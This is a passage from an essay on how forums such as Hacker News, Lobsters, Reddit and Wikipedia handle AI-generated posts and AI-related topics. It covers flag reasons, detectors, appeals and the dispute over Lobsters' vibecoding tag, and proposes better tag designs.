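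This argument is speculative, with no measurements from communities that have tried it. On Reddit, the loss of deliberation may be smaller than it sounds, because automated tools already made more than two-thirds of moderators' removals. Nobody deliberates when Automod deletes a post for containing a forbidden word, and a model that understands context might make fewer silly mistakes. But a moderator can find the word that triggered Automod and remove it from the list. If a model misjudges a joke, rewording the rule may fix that case but also change how the model handles other posts.

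The objection is strongest when a model removes posts by itself. If it only queues them for review, moderators still see the difficult cases and can argue about them, but they still have to read the posts.

### Flags with and without reasons

Flags spread the work of moderation across a site's readers. On Hacker News, flags don't include a reason, so ten flags on a story might mean that readers thought it was an advert, found it stupid or suspected a model had written it. The story sinks whatever the reason, but its author can't tell why, and a moderator who wants to check the flags has to guess what to look for.

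Lobsters members choose a reason when they flag content, and the February 2026 *Proposal* recommended adding "AI generated" to the list. This reason would cover text or code that a model expanded from a prompt, with no human mind substantially behind it. The member who proposed it thought a separate reason would clear up the confusion over spam flags and, over time, teach people to recognise generated text.

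dang's July 2026 plan was a bigger change, because it would introduce reasons for every kind of flag on Hacker News, including suspected AI generation. It isn't clear whether either site has gone ahead.

Flag reasons could also make detectors more useful. In the earlier example of a site where 5% of posts are generated, 83% of the posts the detector marked were generated. If moderators ran it only on posts that members had flagged as AI, and 40% of those were generated, that share would rise to 98%. It would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because human posts that look generated to readers may also look generated to a detector.

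On its own, an AI flag is only as reliable as the judgment of the person who clicks it, and in Russell and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced readers were no better than chance at spotting AI text. Flags do let people raise a suspicion privately, without humiliating anyone in the comments. But if the site lowers a post's rank as soon as the flags arrive, it punishes the author before anyone has checked.

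### Flagging a subject

Some readers who are tired of AI news will flag a good article because it is about AI. A flag option labelled just "AI" would encourage this, so the wording in the Lobsters proposal, "AI generated", is better. People may still misuse it, as they did the vibecoding tag.

A few readers who flag everything about AI can get a story hidden. Suppose one reader in 100 does this, and the site hides any story with five flags. An AI story that 200 people see gets two such flags on average and has about a 5% chance of being hidden. If 1,000 people see it, it gets ten on average and the chance rises to about 97%. A fixed threshold therefore works worst on the most popular stories, even when nobody coordinates the flagging. Comparing flags with views or upvotes would help. Vouching already helps on Hacker News.

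Organised flagging is hard to spot because each flag looks like an ordinary complaint. People already cast fake votes on Reddit on a large scale, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't fake flags too. A company could use accounts it controls to flag a critical review as AI-generated, and the reviewer would struggle to prove they wrote it.

Reddit already has trouble with another kind of false report. Users can report that someone may be at risk of suicide, which sends that person a message about where to get help, and some use this to harass others. In September 2026, Reddit began rolling out a change that blocks reports it judges abusive, so they send no message and never reach the moderators. The person who made the report gets a warning, which they can appeal. Something similar might work for AI flags, though an honest mistake about whether AI wrote a post is much harder to tell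 from a malicious flag.

### The work left for moderators

By Reddit's figures, moderators manually removed about 138,000 posts and comments a day in late 2025. If each removal took a minute, that is 2,300 hours of unpaid work a day, not counting time spent reading what they decided to keep.

Gilbert writes that AskHistorians moderators used to judge whether an answer showed real expertise, and now also judge whether a human wrote it. The subreddit is meant for long, careful answers from people who know the history, but Reddit's voting favours whatever is posted first. Moderators therefore remove jokes, links and short answers to leave room for an expert who may need hours to write. A generated answer can be posted as quickly as a joke, but it looks like an expert's.

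Checking an account's history used to help, but Reddit now lets users hide it. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, moderators reported that bot farms were using this option to hide coordinated posting. Reddit's systems can still access the hidden posts, so the change mainly affects volunteers.

Wikipedia reduces the work by limiting fast deletion to clear cases. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a generated page without the usual week-long discussion if it shows that nobody reviewed it, for example because it contains a sentence the chatbot addressed to its user or cites books that don't exist. Suspicious style isn't enough by itself. The rule should rarely affect careful human writers, and administrators don't need a detector to apply it. But it doesn't cover generated pages whose submitters removed the chatbot's remarks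 and checked the references, so editors have to handle those through the slower, ordinary process.

Flags from readers are of little use when the moderator who receives them works for the company that wrote the posts. Ahmed said that some of her customers had got chatbots to quote them after becoming moderators of new subreddits about their own industries.

### Getting a post back

AskHistorians lets people appeal when moderators wrongly decide that they used AI, according to Gilbert. An appeal can restore an answer, but the writer first has to argue with strangers about whether they wrote it themselves. A marketer with fifty accounts loses much less from a decision, whether it is right or wrong, because they can move on to another account.

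Authors also need to know that their post has been removed. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices to authors when a moderator removes their post by hand without giving a reason. The notices don't give a reason either, so an author who wants one has to ask the moderators, which gives them another message to answer. The test doesn't cover comments or anything that Automod removes.

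## Objections to topic filters, and their record in use

A topic filter leaves posts up, so authors have no removal to appeal. But it can hide stories that readers would have enjoyed, and an author whose post is wrongly tagged can lose readers. Hacker News has never had topic tags. Lobsters has had a tag for AI coding tools since April 2025, and its members have argued about it for much of that time.

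### One front page for everyone

Hacker News's moderator, dang, has said that the site has "always resisted" tags, though he might not rule them out. Members keep asking for a way to separate AI from other topics. In March 2026, in a thread about lcamtuf's article on AI's share of the front page, one member joked about adding an AI category. tptacek took the suggestion seriously and argued against it, then apologised, explaining that the idea "comes up constantly". A copy of the thread is on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News.

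tptacek's objection was that Hacker News doesn't divide stories by subject, which makes it very different from Reddit. On a shared page, people come across things they would never have looked for. The front page at the time included a story about 5,200 holes that an ancient society had carved into a Peruvian mountain, and few programmers would have thought to follow that as a topic.

Members can also talk to one another more easily if they have seen the same stories. On Lobsters, a story doesn't appear for readers who have hidden any of its tags, so each extra tag can reduce its audience. If one reader in five hides each tag, and hiding one tag doesn't make a reader more or less likely to hide another, about half of readers can see a story with three tags (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

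Readers who use a filter can't tell whether they would have liked the stories it hides, because they never see them.

In the same thread, csande17 replied that Hacker News already has something like sections. Ask HN and Show HN posts have their own pages and can reach the front page, but are less likely to. The site could add a "/slop" section for AI posts and adjust the ranking so fewer appeared on the front page at once. Unlike a personal filter, this would change the front page for everyone.

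The member who made the joke had a simpler solution, which was to skip AI stories when tired of them. This is easy when there are two or three on the page, but tedious when they take up nearly half of it.

A shared page also doesn't help people who leave. One member of the Haskell forum wrote in *(Yet another) category suggestion* that endless debates about language models were driving them away from that forum and from Lobsters, the only two social sites they still read. But Lobsters already let them hide the subject, so a filter evidently isn't enough for everyone.

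### AI in stories about other things

tptacek also expected that it would become very difficult to separate discussions of AI from discussions of software development. The copy of the front page that frontpage kept gives some idea of how difficult it already was. Judging by their titles, 13 of the 30 entries involved AI. Nine were easy to classify, such as a tool that controls what the coding program Claude Code may do. The other four were harder.

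| Story | Why someone who hides AI might still want it |
|---|---|
| Hacker News's new rule against generated comments | It applies to every member |
| Atlassian cutting about 1,600 jobs as it turns to AI | It is news about a large software company |
| A first-person account of a job interview with an AI bot | It is about looking for work |
| A 2020 tool that explains one kind of neural network | It is about an older technology, not chatbots |

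The new rule was by far the most popular story on the page, with almost 3,000 points. People tired of AI would probably have been pleased to read it, but a broad AI filter would have hidden it from them.

But nine of the 13 stories were easy to classify, and many readers would accept losing the other four to avoid those nine. The objection will become more serious if most programming articles come to involve a model in some way. Readers who hid AI stories would then miss most of what they visit the site to read, while a narrower filter might hide very little.

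### Members who stop looking after a topic

If careful members hide a topic and stop correcting its tags and reporting its worst posts, the topic may get worse for everyone who still reads it. The front page can get worse too, because visitors who haven't set filters still see the topic there.

People who hide a topic can still post about it, adding to a part of the site they have chosen not to read. In March 2026, pushcx, the administrator of Lobsters, wrote in his log that submitting stories under tags one has hidden was "maybe a little cowardly".

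This objection assumes that the people who hide a topic would otherwise have looked after it. Some would have, but others would have started quarrels. It hurts a topic a lot when an experienced programmer who used to point out bad advice hides it, but little when a quarrelsome member does.

### The dispute over the vibecoding tag

People disagreed about what "vibe coding" meant before Lobsters had a tag for it. In *Semantic Diffusion*, Willison complained that people used the term for any code a model wrote, not just code that nobody reviewed.

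A few days after pushcx created the tag, Willison (2025) asked how much help from a model it takes before programming becomes vibe coding. He wondered whether it counts if an editor completes a single line, or if a programmer copies code from Stack Overflow without knowing that someone generated it with a model. He concluded that there was no clear boundary.

Lobsters members therefore had to decide for themselves when to use the tag, and some applied it very widely. On the stream where pushcx created the tag, one viewer had suggested that members "retag aggressively" for a few weeks, hoping that people who hated the subject would then hide it. By February 2026, *Proposal*, written by a member, described the tag as a "dumping ground" for anything a model had been involved in.

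Some members who dislike generated projects may have used the vibecoding tag to express disapproval. Lobsters members had used downvotes in a similar way. The downvote arrow used to ask for a reason, and members who simply disagreed with a comment picked one at random. When pushcx asked why a comment was spam, they would answer that it repeated something they didn't like. He removed the arrow because moderators could learn nothing from reasons like these.

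The name made this worse. A member of the Haskell forum called it "somewhat pejorative", and under the original definition it suggests that an author didn't check the code. A programmer who reads and tests every line a model writes could reasonably resent it.

Several threads on Lobsters debated a new name for the "vibe coding" tag. In January 2026, pushcx recalled that some members had wanted something like "LLM coding tools", but said that people who used to object to the term "vibe coding" were now using it on Bluesky. He called AI the most contentious topic in the field and on the site, and didn't want to settle the matter at the end of a long stream. A viewer who called the tag "a good compromise in that it satisfies nobody" had hidden it but was still seeing stories about language models.

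On 8 June 2026 the member LAC-Tech posted *Can we stop tagging every thing as vibecoding?*, which appears in a snapshot of the site in oanor's *Lobsters API*. LAC-Tech complained that any article with the slightest mention of AI got the tag. One example was "To my students", which LAC-Tech said contained only one passing reference to people racing to build intelligent machines. Another was a code project with no mention of AI in its introduction and none of the instruction files programmers write for AI tools.

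LAC-Tech predicted that someone would tag the complaint itself as vibecoding, and by that evening someone had. Members who had hidden the tag, some of whom were probably applying it too widely, wouldn't see the complaint unless they looked for it. It still received 112 points and 66 comments.

oanor's snapshot shows 25 stories at the top of the site that evening, and four of them had the vibecoding tag. Two of the four were "To my students", with 280 points, and LAC-Tech's complaint. These were the two highest-scoring stories on the list, and a reader who had hidden the tag would have missed both. The same reader would still have seen "Cleaning up after AI rockstar developers", which had only the tag for team practices. That story was half an hour old, so members had had little time to correct it.

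By then, according to the site's tag descriptions, "ai" was for developing artificial intelligence, "vibecoding" was for using it, and submitters were not to combine the two. This helps researchers and programmers each find the stories they want. But "using AI" can describe either an article about coding with a model or a program whose author happened to use one, so the description doesn't settle the main dispute.

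The tag kept its name. pushcx recorded no new name in his log, which runs to mid-July, though in May he was working on an early draft of a guideline about language models.

### What a wrong tag costs an author

Stories with the vibecoding tag can lose votes because members who hide the tag never see those stories. If these members would have cast 20% of a story's votes, losing those votes lowers its rank under the Lobsters formula as much as making the story about two hours older (22 × log₁₀ 1.25). That is less than half of the ranking penalty that pushcx considered and rejected.

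The loss matters most for a story that has the tag by mistake. People who hide the vibecoding tag might have enjoyed "To my students", and some of them would have voted for it. They would probably have given few upvotes to a story that really is about AI coding tools, and hiding it may spare the author some flags.

Authors therefore have a reason to leave the tag off even when it applies. The site can ban people who do this deliberately, but an author who used a model only for the tests may think the tag doesn't apply.

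### Why one tag can't serve everyone

A member of the Haskell forum said the Lobsters tag works badly because people who use it to hide stories apply it to anything even vaguely related to language models. People who want to read about the models then can't tell which stories are really about them. Lobsters members also keep arguing under individual stories about whether the tag belongs there.

Suppose a site receives 100 stories in a week. Ten are about coding with AI, 20 others mention AI in passing or come from someone who used a model, and 70 have nothing to do with AI. Alice hides the tag and wants to avoid all 30 stories connected to AI. Ben follows the tag and wants only the ten about coding with AI.

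| Stories that have the tag | Unwanted stories Alice still sees | Share of tagged stories that Ben wants |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 about coding with AI | 20 | 100% |
| Those 10 and half of the other 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All 30 | 0 | 33% |

Each extra story that gets the tag makes the site better for Alice but the tag worse for Ben, so they could agree about what every story contains and still disagree about which ones to tag.

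Not everyone who hides a tag is like Alice. Carol only wants to avoid articles about coding with AI, and would be annoyed to miss a good one that mentions a model in passing. She and Ben want the tag on the same ten stories, but they may still disagree when they can't tell from a title what a story is about. Each of them should want the tag when the chance that the story is about coding with AI is higher than:

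cost of a wrong tag ÷ (cost of a wrong tag + cost of a missing tag)

If Carol minds seeing an unwanted story three times as much as missing a good one, she will want the tag whenever the chance that a story is unwanted is above 25% (1 ÷ (1 + 3)). If Ben minds both mistakes equally, he will want it only above 50%. They disagree only about stories for which the chance is between 25% and 50%.

Hiding a tag also makes tagging mistakes harder to correct. Users who hide a tag still see stories that should have it but don't, while stories tagged by mistake are hidden from them. They will therefore suggest adding the tag much more often than removing it, even if they are trying to be fair.

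Readers who follow the tag and authors who object to it have to correct cases where it was wrongly applied. In oanor's snapshot, "To my students" still had the tag almost two days after submission and about 12 hours after LAC-Tech's popular complaint. Many members may have thought the tag was right, or too few may have bothered to suggest a change.

### Who is left to vote

Filters could also change which AI stories do well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 600 enthusiasts and 400 sceptics see two articles, one praising a new coding tool and one criticising it. The favourable article gets 60 votes if 10% of the enthusiasts and none of the sceptics upvote it, and the critical one also gets 60 if 2% of the enthusiasts and 12% of the sceptics do.

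If all the sceptics hide the topic, the favourable article still gets 60 votes, but the critical one gets only 12. On Lobsters, that gap would set the critical article back as much as being 15 hours older (22 × log₁₀ 5). Readers who haven't hidden anything would then see mostly praise for the tool, and might think the site's members had come to agree about it.

No published data show that this has happened, and the available figures suggest that many sceptics had not hidden the vibecoding tag. Vibecoding stories attracted about one in seven of the site's comments in the tag's first three months, calculated from percentages in *All roads that lead to Rome* (pushcx, 2025). Members flagged 7.4% of those comments, compared with about 3.8% of comments elsewhere, though the difference could also reflect disputes among enthusiasts.

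Two new stories with the tag also scored poorly in oanor's June snapshot. "Software Design in the Age of AI" was at −1, meaning flags outnumbered upvotes, and the other was at zero. These scores would be surprising if only enthusiasts were voting, but two stories are far too few to settle the question.

The number of people who hide the tag also limits the effect. About 1,100 people used the site each day in the summer of 2025, and 434 members were hiding vibecoding the following January. If all 434 visited daily, they would make up about two-fifths of daily users, but the true share is probably much smaller because some will have stopped visiting or come only occasionally.

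The evidence from other tags is also inconclusive. In December 2025, pushcx discussed how stories tagged audio or video were getting fewer votes and comments. Filters may have contributed, but many people would rather read an article than watch an hour-long talk, whether or not they have hidden the tag.

pushcx offers to run members' queries on the site's database during his streams, so someone could test this fairly easily. They could look at the members who now hide vibecoding and see how they used to vote on AI stories. If those members had upvoted many critical articles before hiding the tag, their absence would matter. If they had hardly voted on the subject at all, it would make little difference to the ranking.

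### What studies of other filters suggest

Twitter users who wanted protection from harassment could subscribe to shared lists that automatically blocked accounts. Jhaver, Ghoshal and colleagues (2018), in *Online Harassment and Content Moderation*, interviewed people who used these lists and people who were on them. The lists didn't protect their users well enough, yet many of the people on them felt they had done nothing to deserve being blocked. The two groups also disagreed on what counted as harassment.

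One such list, the Good Game Auto Blocker, included accounts that followed more than one prominent supporter of GamerGate, a campaign notorious for the harassment of women in the games industry. A journalist covering the campaign might well have followed several. As with the vibecoding tag, subscribers had good reason to prefer a broad list, but its errors mostly harmed the people listed by mistake.

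The comparison has limits. Someone escaping threats may reasonably accept many wrongly blocked accounts, but a reader bored with AI has less reason to accept many wrongly hidden stories. A wrong topic tag also affects only one story, rather than everything an account posts, as a blocklist does.

Filters that people set up for themselves avoid some of these disputes, but they take work. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed 24 social media users several designs, including word filters and sliders for how much toxic content to allow. Participants wanted a clearer idea of what each setting would hide. Before a reader switches on a filter, a site could list the stories that the filter would have removed from yesterday's front page.

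Whether filters narrow what people read depends on what they would have read otherwise. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who worked at Facebook, studied 10.1 million of its American users in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They found that users' choices of what to click did more than the site's ranking to limit how much political news they saw from the other side.

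A reader who already skips every AI headline would likewise lose little by hiding them, though headlines inform even people who don't click on them. Someone who scrolls past a dozen stories about a new model at least learns that it exists, and might open the thirteenth if it concerned their job. Neither the Facebook study nor the Twitter study looked at topic filters on a forum, so they can't show how often this happens.

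### Better tags

The most obvious improvement is to have one tag for posts about AI and another for posts made with it.

| Post | About AI | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written review of a coding model | Yes | No |
| A generated guide to pruning roses | No | Yes |
| A vibe-coded program for managing AI agents | Yes | Yes |
| A letter to students that mentions AI once | No | No |

On Lobsters, the vibecoding tag could end up on any of the four. With separate tags for topic and authorship, someone who dislikes generated text could still read the review, and someone tired of AI news could still read about roses. The authorship tag would have all the problems of authorship labels, but members could stop using the topic tag to mark generated posts.

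Neutral names would make both tags easier to accept. "About AI" doesn't suggest that anyone was careless, so authors would have less reason to dispute it. But a new name alone wouldn't have kept the tag off "To my students", since members could have applied "LLM coding tools" just as widely.

A tag with a value judgement in its name would probably fail. When viewers of the January stream joked about having "good AI" and "bad AI" tags, one pointed out that people who made bad AI content would label it as good.

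Members of a forum for the programming language Zig considered marking human work instead. In *Ziggit and Large Language Models*, one member liked the idea of a "handmade" tag, with a note about any parts that weren't. An author might say that they wrote the main code but a model wrote some of the tests. Authors would have little reason to resent this label, though some would have a reason to claim it falsely. Another member accepted that it might be impossible to check such statements properly and hoped that people would be honest.

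Even with the tag split, Alice and Ben would still disagree on how much AI a story needs before it counts as being about AI. A relevance score would suit them better. LessWrong members already vote on how relevant a tag is to each post. If a site let each reader choose a cut-off for that score, Alice could hide every story with a slight connection to AI and Ben could follow only those with a strong one. A small site may struggle to get enough votes for reliable scores.

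In the Hacker News thread on frontpage, a member suggested giving each person about five tags of their own, which they could put on posts or whole websites. Others could see which tags people were using. This would let members define AI differently, but each would have to do their own tagging unless they could also borrow tags from someone whose judgement they trusted. Borrowed tags would work much like Twitter's blocklists, and authors would similarly complain about unfair tags.

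Filters should also be off by default, as they are on Lobsters. Most people never change a site's settings, so turning a filter on for everyone would have nearly the same effect as removing the topic from the front page. A newcomer might not realise that the site discussed AI.

Lobsters requires several members to agree on a change of tags. This stops one annoyed reader from mislabelling a story, but it doesn't help much if most of those suggesting changes want the tag applied widely. The site could ask for agreement from at least one member who follows the tag or hasn't hidden it. It could also ask people who add the tag to quote the part of the story that is about AI, which would make them look for more than a passing mention.

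Sites could make hidden stories easier to check as well. The bottom of the page might show how many stories a reader's filters had hidden, with a link to the titles. Sites could also let readers opt to see filtered stories that became exceptionally popular. A threshold of 100 points would have let through both "To my students" and LAC-Tech's complaint.

Topic filters probably shouldn't hide announcements about the site. Members who hide AI posts still have to follow a rule about generated comments, and those who hide the vibecoding tag should be able to take part in a debate about how that tag should be used.
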